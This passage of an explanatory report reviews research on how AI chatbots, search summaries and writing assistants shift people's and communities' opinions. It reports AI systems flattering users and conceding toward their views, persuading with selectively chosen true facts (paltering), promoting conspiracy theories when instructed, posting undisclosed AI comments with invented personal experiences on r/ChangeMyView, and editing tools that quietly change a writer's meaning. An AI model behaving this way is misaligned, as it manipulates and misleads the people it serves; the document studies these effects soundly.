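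Flattery leaves the content of an answer unchanged, but a sycophantic system may also change its position. In the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, people debated a chatbot that argued the opposite side, and the chatbot moved further toward their position than they moved toward its. After each conversation, the researchers had the model rate the topic, taking the conversation into account. Its rating had moved by an average of 1.19 points on the five-point scale, or 1.48 points if it had personal information about the participant. The average gap between a participant's rating and the standard chatbot's fell from 3.46 points to 1.71.

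In 133 of the 166 conversations, the person and the chatbot moved closer together in their positions without swapping sides. The chatbot moved more in 89 of these, and the person moved more in 36. A change of position by either one was most likely after the person told a story from their own life.

These figures probably exaggerate how far a chatbot moves toward a user's opinion in ordinary use. The researchers set its starting position almost as far from each participant's as the scale allowed, so nearly any change brought it closer. Conceding a point in a debate may also be a sensible response to a good argument. Still, by the end of the conversation, the chatbot usually disagreed with the person much less than it had at the start.

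A chatbot that adapts to each member has a different effect on a community from one that tells everybody the same thing. Suppose each of the ten cyclists moves one fifth of the way from their own score towards the position of the answer they read:

new score = old score + 0.2 × (answer's position − old score)

| Answer that each member reads | Scores of the ten members afterwards | Average | Mean distance from the average |
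|---|---|---|---|
| No answer | 20, 30, 30, 40, 50, 50, 60, 70, 70, 80 | 50 | 16 |
| The same answer for everyone, at 60 | 28, 36, 36, 44, 52, 52, 60, 68, 68, 76 | 52 | 12.8 |
| An answer at the member's own score | 20, 30, 30, 40, 50, 50, 60, 70, 70, 80 | 50 | 16 |
| An answer 10 points further from the middle than the member's own score (members at 50 get an answer at 50) | 18, 28, 28, 38, 50, 50, 62, 72, 72, 82 | 50 | 17.6 |

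When every member gets the same answer, the difference between any two members' opinions shrinks by a fifth, because both move towards the same point. A balanced answer at 50 would narrow the spread as much as the slanted answer at 60; the slant only affects which point they move towards. If each member instead gets an answer that matches their own view, nobody moves and the disagreement stays the same. If each gets a stronger version of what they already think, their opinions drift apart.

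A single neutral question gives the system little to adapt to, so one-off answers should mostly have the same effect as the shared answer. The system has more opportunity to adapt its answers to the user in a long conversation, when a question is loaded, or when it remembers its users. The experiments described here did not measure the spread of opinion in a group, so the table shows only what would follow if people's opinions moved in this simple way.

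### Fewer visits to the sources

Readers can guard against a lean in an answer by opening its sources, and most community answering systems provide links for this purpose. *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) tested how AI Overviews, the summaries Google shows with many of its search results, affect the number of people who click through to other websites.

In January 2026 the researchers recruited 1,065 Americans who installed a Chrome extension and kept it for two weeks. For 374 of them, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the ordinary results up. Another 396 used Google as usual. The remaining 295 got Google's conversational AI Mode for every search. Many of them dropped out or got around the extension, so the researchers draw no firm conclusions from this group.

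The comparison between the first two groups is unusually realistic because people searched for whatever they wanted on their own computers, and more than 95% either noticed no change or weren't sure whether anything had changed. About 42% of searches triggered an AI Overview. In these searches, people who saw the overview averaged 0.38 clicks per search to outside websites, excluding advertisements, while people whose overview the extension had removed averaged 0.61. People made no such clicks in 72% of searches with the overview and 54% of those without it. Where Google had no overview to show, the two groups behaved alike, as expected if the overviews caused the difference.

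These numbers, from an April draft, amount to a 38% fall in clicks. In a later account of the study, Agarwal and Sen put the fall at 39.8%. Pew Research Center had found a similar pattern without an experiment. According to Fortune (2025), 8% of users who encountered an AI summary clicked on an ordinary link, half the rate among users who saw no summary. Part of that difference could come from the questions themselves, since Google may show summaries for questions that need fewer clicks anyway. The experiment rules out this explanation for its own participants.

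Links inside the overviews did little to make up for the lost visits, accounting for only about 8% of all clicks. When people visited a website, they stayed about as long whether or not they had seen an overview. They also gave similar ratings with and without the overviews for the quality of their search results and how easily they found information.

The drop in clicks occurred almost entirely when the overview was at the top of the page. When it appeared lower down, people made 0.68 clicks with it and 0.69 without it. Google chooses the position and may put overviews lower for questions that send people to other websites anyway, so moving an overview down might not restore the clicks. A forum could test this by randomly placing its own system's answers above or below the threads.

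If a community's system has a similar effect, members won't check most of its answers. This is harmless when the question is about a shop's opening hours. But on a disputed question, members who don't open the thread won't see how old the posts are, who wrote them or what others replied. They may not learn that the post behind a confident sentence drew twenty objections. The experiment did not record what people believed or why they clicked, so it can't show that fewer clicks led to more mistakes. It does show that links are a poor safeguard if the answer makes people less likely to use them. In the mock search experiment, a one-sided summary still had an effect when the opposing results were on the same page.

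### Trials in which chatbots did no worse than web search

The most reassuring evidence is a British study, *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025). Most of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. The team surveyed 2,499 people after the July 2024 general election and estimated that up to 13% of eligible voters had used a chatbot to find political information relevant to their vote. They then ran randomised trials with 2,858 other people.

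The comparison with web search involved 1,147 of these participants. Each rated true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy on a seven-point scale. The true statements came from reports by think tanks with differing political orientations. Participants then researched two of the four topics, either with a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) or with a search engine, and rated the statements again. The other two topics served as a control.

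People who did research with a chatbot or with search came to believe true statements more and false statements less, and the improvement was nearly the same with both tools. Chatbot users finished in about 18 minutes on average, compared with 20 for search users. In *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, the UK AI Security Institute contrasts this result with the worry that a single fluent answer gives people a narrower or less reliable picture than a list of varied sources.

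The trial does not settle whether chatbots and search are equally effective. In the researchers' statistical model, doing research widened the gap between belief in true statements and belief in false ones by 0.26. The estimated difference between chatbots and search was 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.13. The researchers had decided in advance to treat differences smaller than 0.05 as negligible, but the interval extends well beyond that in both directions. The data are therefore also compatible with a modest advantage for either tool, up to half the size of the effect of doing research.

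The trial measured political views as well as knowledge. People who researched a topic agreed more with progressive statements about it and less with conservative ones, and this shift was also about the same whether they used a chatbot or a search engine. The cause may be something the two tools share, such as the facts themselves or what people have published on the web, but the trial can't distinguish between these.

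In separate trials with the other 1,711 participants, some used a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had instructed to be persuasive or to support the user's existing beliefs. Neither instruction made GPT-4o change beliefs more than the standard version did. In the ranked-choice voting experiment, by contrast, a sycophantic tone did have an effect. People may be easier to persuade about an obscure voting system than about immigration, on which most already have a view. The British participants were also looking for facts, which may have given the chatbot fewer chances to flatter them.

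The chatbots in these trials were older models that answered mostly from their training, while newer ones search the web as they answer. The search engine had no AI summaries, which have since become common. Repeating the comparison today would often mean comparing one AI answer with another.

### How an accurate answer can still lean

A chatbot can teach people as much as a search engine does and still shift their opinions, because people learn only the facts that its answer includes. Suppose closing the High Street would reduce accidents, bring shops more customers, make bus journeys six minutes longer and remove twelve parking spaces for disabled drivers. One accurate answer mentions the accidents and the shops, and another mentions the buses and the parking. Readers of either answer would score two points higher than before on a test of all four facts, but the two groups would probably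 move in opposite directions on whether the city should close the street.

A knowledge test therefore can't detect this kind of lean unless researchers separately check which facts people learned. The British trials are harder to set aside because they also measured political views. They found no sign that chatbots leaned further than web search on four familiar topics. The American experiment on history found a small lean, compared with Wikipedia, on two unfamiliar ones. Both results can be right, since the topics and comparison texts were different. A trial of 1,147 people might also have missed an effect as small as 2.5 points out of 100.

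Familiarity probably explains part of the difference. The benefit summaries on the mock search pages had more effect on people who knew less about the topic, and prior exposure reduced the effect in the ranked-choice voting experiment. If the same holds in a community, an answer about the High Street will hardly change the opinion of a regular who has argued about it for years, but it may shift a newcomer's by several points. The regular's opinion may also shift by several points on a new subject where the forum has no settled view.

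The style of an answer also affects how much it changes people's beliefs. Wu and colleagues asked participants to imagine belonging to a discussion board, then showed them AI comments that varied in detail and confidence. Participants also checked factual claims with the help of AI answers. Across both tasks, moderately confident responses with many facts, statistics and citations changed beliefs the most. Highly confident responses also changed how strongly people held their beliefs, but persuaded fewer of them to change sides.

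A well-made community answering system writes in much the same way, with specific claims, a citation for each and some hedging. This careful style helps readers if the answer's facts fairly represent what the community has written. If the system has left out the buses and the parking, the style makes readers less likely to suspect the omission.

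## Experiments in which a chatbot tries to change people's minds

When researchers tell a chatbot to persuade someone, a conversation of about ten minutes typically moves the person's opinion by around 10 points on a 100-point scale. A community answering system usually has no such instruction, so this figure is closer to an upper limit than a prediction. It is roughly how far opinions could move if the operator gave the system a side to argue. In these experiments, the most important feature of a persuasive reply seems to be that it supplies relevant facts, which is also what people want from an answering system.

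### Arguing about 707 political issues

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, by Hackenburg and colleagues, reports the largest set of experiments. The researchers gave 19 language models positions to argue on 707 issues, balanced between left and right. Participants could stop after two exchanges and still receive their fee, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes.

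On average, a conversation moved opinions 9.4 points towards the chatbot's side. Some participants read a 200-word persuasive message instead. Talking to GPT-4o moved opinions 41% more than reading its message, and talking to GPT-4.5 moved them 52% more, which implies that a message alone moved them about 7 points. The smaller figure is the better guide to a system that gives only one answer, and it is close to the 8 points by which one-sided summaries moved readers of a search page in the experiment by Xu and colleagues.

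The researchers also varied the chatbot to see what made it more persuasive.

| Change to the chatbot | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computation in its initial training | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.5 |
| Picking each reply with a model that predicts persuasion: open models | 2.3 |
| Picking each reply with a model that predicts persuasion: commercial models | 0.6 |
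| An instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of a plain instruction to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Information about the person | 0.4 |

The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least twelve replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This method made a small open model about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

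The two versions of GPT-4o were probably about the same size and differed in the further training OpenAI gave them. Many forums would rent a model rather than build one, so a developer's update could make a forum's answers more persuasive without anyone on the forum choosing that change.

Telling the model to use facts worked better than seven other strategies. Simply telling it to be persuasive worked better than moral reframing (appealing to the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (asking about personal experience and listening), two techniques that human campaigners use. The best combination of model, training and instructions had an estimated effect of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who were initially opposed.

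Chatbots can also change how people see candidates during a real campaign. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, Lin and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to talk to a chatbot that supported one of the leading candidates. Opinions shifted by about 4 points in the 2024 American presidential race and by up to about 10 in the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections, and some of the shift remained after a month. Americans may have moved less because most had already heard a great deal about Donald Trump.

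### Debaters, fundraisers and a slowed-down AI

A 10-point shift is hard to judge without knowing what a person could achieve in the same conversation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* with 6,923 people, who had 18,978 text conversations. The researchers did not tell them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. In three of the four experiments, the persuaders argued for positions on British policy, and the best human persuaders won up to £1,000.

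| Persuader | Experience and preparation | Shift towards the persuader's side, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey participants | None | 4.7 |
| Professional fundraisers | Typically about 10,000 conversations in their careers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | About 13 conversations in the tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
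| The same debaters after coaching | A further 8 hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 |
| AI | An instruction to use facts | About 13 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the policy positions that everyone argued. For the coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them. They could also look up how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and see what the AI would have said at any point. They then made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only about one point, which could be due to chance.

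The AI's advantage came largely from writing more and faster. Its replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters (estimated difference zero, 95% interval −1.7 to 1.6 points).

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to the AI, to a professional fundraiser or to a chatbot about something unrelated. Compared with the unrelated chat, the AI increased the average donation by 21 pence and the fundraisers increased it by 7 pence, although the fundraisers' firm had previously raised more than £800,000 for the same charity.

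All of these persuaders were strangers to the people they talked to. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that the AI may not be more persuasive than people the audience already knows and trusts. On a forum, a regular who has given good advice for ten years may be more persuasive than a world champion debater.

### Is it the facts?

Information density is the number of checkable factual claims in a message or conversation. In *Levers*, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 more points of persuasion. In the later experiments, slowing the AI down reduced its claims from about 37 to about 12 per conversation and its effect by 4.2 points. After accounting for the number of claims, the researchers found no clear difference between human and AI persuaders.

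The later figures come to about 0.17 points per claim, so extra claims may matter less when there are already many. The comparison is rough because the two sets of experiments used different models. Neither set varied only the number of claims, because a slowed-down AI also writes less of everything else.

A better test is to remove the facts and see whether beliefs still change. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), GPT-4 Turbo talked with 2,190 people about a conspiracy theory they believed and answered their particular reasons with evidence. Their belief fell by about 20%. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) repeated the conversation, changing one feature at a time.

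| Version of the conversation | Fall in belief, in points |
|---|---|
| First experiment: original conversation | 10.9 |
| The AI informs and does not try to persuade | 11.6 |
| Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| The exchange is presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants know the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| The AI persuades without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |
| Second experiment: original conversation | 14.6 |
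| A single message written for the participant | 11.8 |
| A conversation about something unrelated | 1.4 |

Only telling the AI not to use evidence and reasoning clearly weakened the effect. The AI instead used stories, analogies and emotional appeals, such as asking participants to think of the victims of 9/11. The instruction ruled out facts, sources and logical argument together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

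Shorter replies contained about a third fewer claims and worked at least as well, but this does not rule out a benefit from higher information density. The shorter conversations had 8.5 fewer claims, so at 0.3 points per claim the expected loss is about 2.5 points, and the first experiment could reliably detect only differences of 6 points or more. The results are also compatible with the view that a few well-chosen facts are enough.

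A single message had about 79% of the conversation's effect, which is the most relevant result for an answering system. However, the message addressed reasons the participant had just written down, and a forum's system often receives only a short question.

*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) gives a different reason why chatbots persuade. In experiments by Tomaino and Jung, participants discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to a person and others to an AI, but a language model wrote all the replies. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Tomaino's explanation is that people think an AI can't be persuaded, so they see little point in trying.

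Some other evidence counts against this as a general explanation. Costello and colleagues cite an experiment by Boissin and colleagues (2025) in which conspiracy beliefs fell by similar amounts whether people thought they were talking to an AI or a human expert. In the contest with debaters, the AI won even though nobody had told participants it was an AI. Many may have guessed, and the AI seemed more human to them when it was slowed down, so Tomaino's explanation could account for some of the advantage it lost. But slowing the AI mainly lowered participants' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned.

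Both explanations could be right for different questions. The best time to exercise is partly a matter of taste, so few facts could settle it, and a person's willingness to argue may matter more than the evidence. Whether a street closure hurts shops depends much more on evidence. Forum members discuss both kinds of question, and on matters of taste, a member who would have argued with another member might not challenge the system's answer.

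### When the facts are false or misleading

Readers are poor at noticing when a persuasive chatbot gets its facts wrong. In the contest with human persuaders, the share of inaccurate claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether participants felt their partner had made things up. The accuracy of the answers therefore depends mostly on the people who build the system.

Telling a chatbot to use facts can make it less accurate. In *Levers*, an automated check rated 81% of all claims as accurate, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. But the March 2025 version of GPT-4o scored 62% when told to use facts and 78% with other instructions. It may have run out of good evidence and kept making claims anyway. The false claims did not seem to be what persuaded people, since a model told to invent information was no more persuasive than one told to use real facts.

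In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether a chatbot can persuade people of things that are probably false. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A chatbot then argued either that the theory was true, which the researchers call "bunking", or that it was false. The experiments had no control group, but the unrelated conversations in *Just the Facts* changed belief by only 1.4 points.

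| Chatbot | Rise in belief after arguing for the theory | Fall in belief after arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | 4.6 | 11.0 |

The instruction to be accurate cut the effect of bunking by about two-thirds and left debunking roughly as effective as before. In about 15% of the bunking conversations, GPT-4o did not argue for the theory and often argued against it. When it did argue for the theory, it was still less persuasive than without the instruction.

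The remaining 4.6 points matter for a community's system because GPT-4o raised belief mostly with accurate statements. It used suggestive facts without their context, a practice known as paltering. Telling a system to be truthful would therefore rule out an invented survey of shopkeepers but not an answer that leaves out the buses.

In the fourth experiment, the researchers told newer models to argue for or against a theory and allowed them to invent evidence. When told to argue for a theory, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in it by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory despite the same instruction, and belief fell by 14 points. Two forums that gave the same instruction to different models could therefore shift their members' opinions in opposite directions.

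Corrections worked well. In the first experiment, participants who had heard arguments for a conspiracy then talked to a chatbot that rebutted the false claims in those arguments. Their belief in the conspiracy fell by 19 points and ended about 6 points below where it had started. On a forum, though, someone would have to notice the false claims and get the correction to the people who had read them.

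The fourth experiment also asked participants to write a social media post before and after the conversation and to say whether they would share it. After debunking, the proportion willing to share a post supporting the conspiracy fell by 24 percentage points. After bunking, it rose by at most 9 points, and the rise was not statistically clear for any model, even though most models had greatly raised private belief. The researchers suggest that people are more careful about what they say in public. If forum members behave the same way, a system could mislead many of them without much change in what they post.

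### The undisclosed test on r/ChangeMyView

One experiment took place on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They award a "delta" to any reply that changes their view, even partly. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments there from accounts that posed as ordinary members. Some comments included invented experiences, such as those of a rape survivor or a trauma counsellor. The researchers did not disclose that the comments were AI-written, although the forum's rules required it.

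The researchers compared three kinds of AI comment, which were generic comments, comments tailored to the poster, and comments from a model trained to imitate the forum's successful replies. For the tailored comments, a second model guessed the poster's age, sex, politics and other traits from their past posts. According to an unpublished draft, tailored comments earned deltas 18% of the time, generic comments 17%, and imitative comments 9%, compared with about 3% for human comments.

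The researchers told the moderators about the experiment only after finishing it. The moderators made it public in April 2025, complained to the university and asked it to prevent publication. Reddit threatened legal action. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the team decided not to publish.

The draft's figures never went through peer review. Its comparison with human comments is weak because the researchers did not randomly assign posts to receive a human or an AI reply, and human replies on a busy forum include jokes, questions and one-line remarks. Some of the AI's success may also have come from inventing experiences, which an answering system would not normally do. The comparison between tailored and generic comments is more reliable because the researchers assigned posts to them at random. The small difference between the two is consistent with *Levers*.

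A delta shows that someone publicly acknowledged a change of view, but not how large the change was or whether it lasted. The people who awarded deltas had also asked others to change their minds, so the test suggests at most that AI-written arguments can win over some members of a real community who are open to persuasion. It also shows that such comments can easily pass as human, since the draft reported that no member had raised a suspicion about them.

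### From one conversation to a community's average

Felix Simon, who studies the effects of AI at Oxford, accepts that chatbots are persuasive but doubts that they will change public opinion much. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), he argues that persuasiveness is the "easy" part, that getting people's attention is harder, and that views are difficult to shift once people hold them. His earlier article, *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, points out that the participants in *Levers* were paid to talk to a chatbot. Outside an experiment, few people may choose to spend ten minutes arguing about politics with one, and those who do will also meet many competing messages.

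The following illustration, with invented figures, allows for both limited use and fading. If 30% of members use the system, each user moves 4 points and half of that lasts, then:

change in the community's average = 0.30 × 4 × 0.5 = 0.6 points

If only 14% of the shift lasted, the average would move by less than 0.2 points. The calculation leaves out anything the users tell other members. If the other 70% each moved half a point after reading the users' posts, the average would move by 0.95 points instead of 0.6.

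Simon's point about attention applies less to an answering system than to a political campaign. He cites Chen and colleagues' estimate that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a chatbot, including the cost of reaching people, and $100 with traditional methods. A forum doesn't have to pay to reach its members, because they come to its system with questions. They may also be less wary of an answer they asked for than of a campaign message.

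But forum members spend much less time reading an answer than participants spent talking to these chatbots. Long-standing members also tend to know the subject better. So a few points per answer is a more sensible guess than ten, even for a system that argues for one side.

### How long the effect lasts, and what repeated use could change

Most of the change in political attitudes fades. In *Levers*, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after one month. Hackenburg and colleagues questioned participants from the contest with human persuaders again after five to ten months. By then, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared after four and a half months.

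Conspiracy beliefs seem to behave differently. In the 2024 experiment, the drop in belief was almost as large two months later. One possible reason is that participants learned specific facts about a question they rarely encountered again, whereas people keep hearing about taxes and immigration from all sides. A forum's recurring disputes are probably more like taxes and immigration.

The political results suggest that the effect fades quickly at first and then more slowly. If it had kept shrinking by 60% every month, almost nothing would have been left after ten months, but about 14% was. This is only a rough inference, because the one-month and ten-month figures come from different experiments.

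Repeated use could matter more than any single conversation. If each user in the illustration reads a similar answer every month, and half of their total shift fades before the next one, the shift settles between 4 and 8 points. The community's average would then have shifted by 1.2 to 2.4 points, compared with 0.6 for a single answer.

If a small part of each shift never fades, the total has no such limit. For example, if 0.6 points of each 4-point shift were permanent, twelve answers would leave a lasting shift of 7.2 points. That is probably too high, even allowing for fading, because repeated arguments lose force. The answers would also all have to lean the same way, which is more likely when the lean comes from the archive or the model than from the chance results of one search.

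None of these experiments measured the effect of months of regular use, and Hackenburg and colleagues list this as a question for future research. In the conspiracy experiments, Costello and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, but people who used it often were harder to persuade. Regular users may learn to discount what a chatbot tells them, or sceptical people may be more likely to become regular users.

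### Comparing the shift with informed deliberation

The size of a shift in opinion does not show whether it was harmful. One proposal is to compare the shift with the change the same people would make after informed deliberation, a discussion in which they hear accurate information and the best arguments on each side.

The deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin devised in the late 1980s, is one way to measure that change. Organisers survey a random sample of a population and give them briefing materials that people on opposing sides have checked. The participants discuss the issue in small groups with a moderator, question experts who disagree, and then answer the survey again. In 2019, Fishkin and colleagues held one with more than 500 American voters over a long weekend. The share of Republican participants who wanted the country to take fewer refugees fell from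 about two-thirds to about one-third.

To apply this to an answering system, researchers could randomly divide a community's members into three groups. One group would read the system's answers, another would take part in a deliberative poll, and a control group would do neither. If the control group averages 50 on closing the High Street and the deliberators average 58, the standard gives different verdicts on different systems:

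| Average among the system's readers | Difference from the deliberators | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 56 | −2 | Most of the change that deliberation would bring |
| 64 | +6 | The right direction, but nearly twice as far |
| 44 | −14 | The wrong direction |

Even if the averages matched, researchers would also need to compare the spread of opinions and the reasons people gave.

Hackenburg and colleagues use a less demanding test. They argue that, because much political advocacy is already selective or misleading, AI persuasion should be judged by whether it is better or worse than the persuasion it replaces. A system could pass this test and still fail the deliberative one. For example, if members used to rely on a few vocal posters, even a slanted summary might leave them better informed than before, but still far from the view they would reach after hearing both sides.

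The deliberative standard also has problems. A weekend of discussion is expensive, so a community could afford it for only a few questions. Participants may give way to confident speakers or to the rest of their group, so the result isn't necessarily what each person would conclude from the evidence. Somebody also has to decide which arguments and experts to include. If the organisers used the community's own answering system to prepare the briefing, any lean in its answers could affect the deliberators too, and the comparison might not reveal it.

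## AI writing help and the opinions that members post

An AI system can influence a community without answering questions, by helping members write their posts. On the cycling forum, a member might accept a suggested sentence about the High Street or ask an AI tool to polish a draft, and everyone else would read the result as the member's own opinion. In experiments, deliberately slanted writing assistants changed both what people wrote and what they said they believed afterwards. Ordinary editing tools can also shift the opinion in a post, even when instructed to keep its meaning.

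### Autocomplete that takes a side

Earlier studies had suggested that a biased writing assistant could change what people wrote in film and restaurant reviews. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, tested whether such an assistant could also change people's views on a public question. They asked 1,506 Americans to reply to a Reddit-style post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The others had an assistant that ran on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Whenever they paused, it suggested how to continue, and they could accept the suggestion word by word. For half of these people, hidden instructions made the assistant argue that social media is good for society, and for the other half, that it is bad.

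Another 500 people judged the opinion in each sentence. Unaided writers argued that social media is good in 28% of their sentences and bad in 38%. Compared with them, people with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is good, and people with the critical assistant about twice as likely to argue that it is bad.

Laziness explains only part of the shift in opinions. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion, and only 11.5% of their sentences were suggestions accepted whole. The assistant had its largest effect on people who finished in less than 160 seconds, but those who took four to six minutes still shifted about half as much.

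The writers' stated views differed too. In a survey after the task, 45% of the people with the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of the unaided writers. The critical assistant had an effect of similar size in the other direction. The researchers did not ask for opinions beforehand, in case people felt bound by their first answer, so the experiment does not show how much any one person's opinion changed.

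Members of the same team filled this gap with two further experiments, which Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes them in detail. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. Some wrote unaided, and others received suggestions from GPT-3.5 that favoured testing. A third group read a list of the AI's arguments and then wrote without help.

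People who wrote with the slanted suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position than unaided writers, on a scale from 1 to 5. That is roughly 12 points on a 0 to 100 scale, similar to the effect of a nine-minute conversation with a persuasive chatbot. The list of arguments had a smaller effect than the suggestions. Reading an answer from a community answering system is more like reading the list, so the same slanted material would probably change a member's opinion less in an answer than in a writing assistant.

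About 30% of the people who had the assistant accepted none of its words, and their opinions also shifted. Comparing them with unaided writers is not a fair test, because they chose to accept nothing rather than being randomly assigned to do so. But in the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer of its suggestions. If the same was true here, the group that accepted nothing contained more people than average who disagreed with the assistant, which would tend to make any shift look smaller.

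The second experiment measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before each wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Some wrote with GPT-4 suggestions that leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic, and their opinions moved towards the AI's position. The control group's opinions did not move.

The researchers also warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others about it immediately afterwards. Neither reduced the shift, and Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that "nothing helped". Most people had not noticed the bias themselves. Roughly three-quarters of those with an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. The failed warnings are consistent with Fisher and colleagues'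 finding that people who recognised a chatbot's slant changed their opinions about as much as those who did not.

It is unclear why writing with a slanted assistant changes people's opinions. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that people might adjust their views to match what they have just written, or infer their views from it. The suggestions might also keep people thinking about one side's arguments. This last explanation works particularly well for people who accepted no suggestions, although the suggestions may still have changed what they wrote in their own words. In the 2023 experiment, the slant appeared from the first sentence, which counts against the idea that the assistant gradually persuaded people with good arguments.

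All three experiments measured opinions soon after the task, so nobody knows how long the effect lasts. The assistants were far more one-sided than ordinary writing assistants. In the 2023 experiment, judges rated 86% of the assistant's full-sentence suggestions as supporting its assigned side.

### What an editor does to a finished draft

Naaman told Science News that he asks AI for help only after writing down his own thoughts. That way, the first idea is his, but an editing tool can still change it.

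*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who wrote in 2021 that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars, because the perks did not outweigh the cons. The researchers asked Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, to correct only the grammar. It kept the conclusion but changed the reason to the drawbacks not outweighing the benefits, which supports the opposite conclusion. Across 86 such essays, three commercial models changed the meaning much more than the students did when they revised their own drafts, and all three moved the essays in a similar direction.

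To find out whether such changes favour one side, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, gave nine language models two tasks. One was to turn a single-sentence argument into a social media post, and the other was to improve a post that somebody had already written on Twitter. The instructions told the models to keep the writer's voice and meaning. The texts covered 13 topics:

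- abortion, cloning, the death penalty, gun control, marijuana legalisation, the minimum wage, nuclear energy and school uniforms
- atheism, climate change, feminism, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump

The researchers scored the opinion in each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), using five programs that compared the text with examples people had labelled as for or against. Together the programs put about 87% of the Twitter posts on the correct side. The bias of an edit is the edited post's score minus the original's, so an edit that moves a post from 0.60 to 0.65 has a bias of 0.05. In the main analysis, the researchers left out edits that changed a post's side, since a writer would probably refuse to publish them.

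When Gemma 3 12B, a small model from Google, improved the Twitter posts, it moved them towards "in favour" on every topic except atheism. The other models showed broadly the same pattern, though for a few combinations of model and topic the bias was too small to distinguish from zero.

These topics included both Clinton and Trump, so the bias can't simply be a preference for one political party. AI editing may make posts sound more positive in general, and the scoring programs may have counted that tone as support. But tone is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because when the researchers added a conservative viewpoint to the instructions, the bias in favour of abortion weakened and eventually reversed. Human readers would be a better check than the scoring programs, and Tsirtsis and colleagues list this as future work.

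A model's stated opinions only partly predict the bias in its edits. The researchers had each model write a statement about each topic, scored the statements in the same way and compared them with the editing bias. The correlation was 0.41, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that one perfectly predicts the other. Differences in stated opinion therefore account for only about 17% of the differences in bias (0.41 squared). On atheism, the models' statements were favourable, yet their edits tended to push posts against it. A forum that chose its writing tool by giving several models a political questionnaire could therefore end up with one whose edits push posts in a direction it didn't expect or want.

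In the main study of *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 British adults each wrote paragraphs on three political proposals. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then produced another version of each paragraph, and the writers could edit it until it reflected their opinion. About 10,000 other people read the paragraphs without knowing that AI had written any of them.

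The readers rated the AI-assisted writers' opinions as more extreme, by 4.5 points out of 100, and the writers as more confident, by 7.8 points. The writers also seemed more optimistic and less angry, which supports the suspicion that AI edits make a post's tone more positive. The distortion was about half as large when the AI worked from the writer's full paragraph as when it had only a rating or a few bullet points.

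Most writers disliked the idea of seeming more extreme, but they changed the AI's version only 23% of the time and preferred it to their own paragraph 63% of the time. Warning them that AI tends to exaggerate opinions did not make them edit more. Instructing the AI to preserve the writer's position did not help either. The exaggeration fell by 55% when the AI produced several drafts and a second program picked the one closest to the writer's own position. However, writers then preferred the AI's version only 49% of the time, compared with 59% without the correction, so a company that wants people to use its writing tool has little reason to add it.

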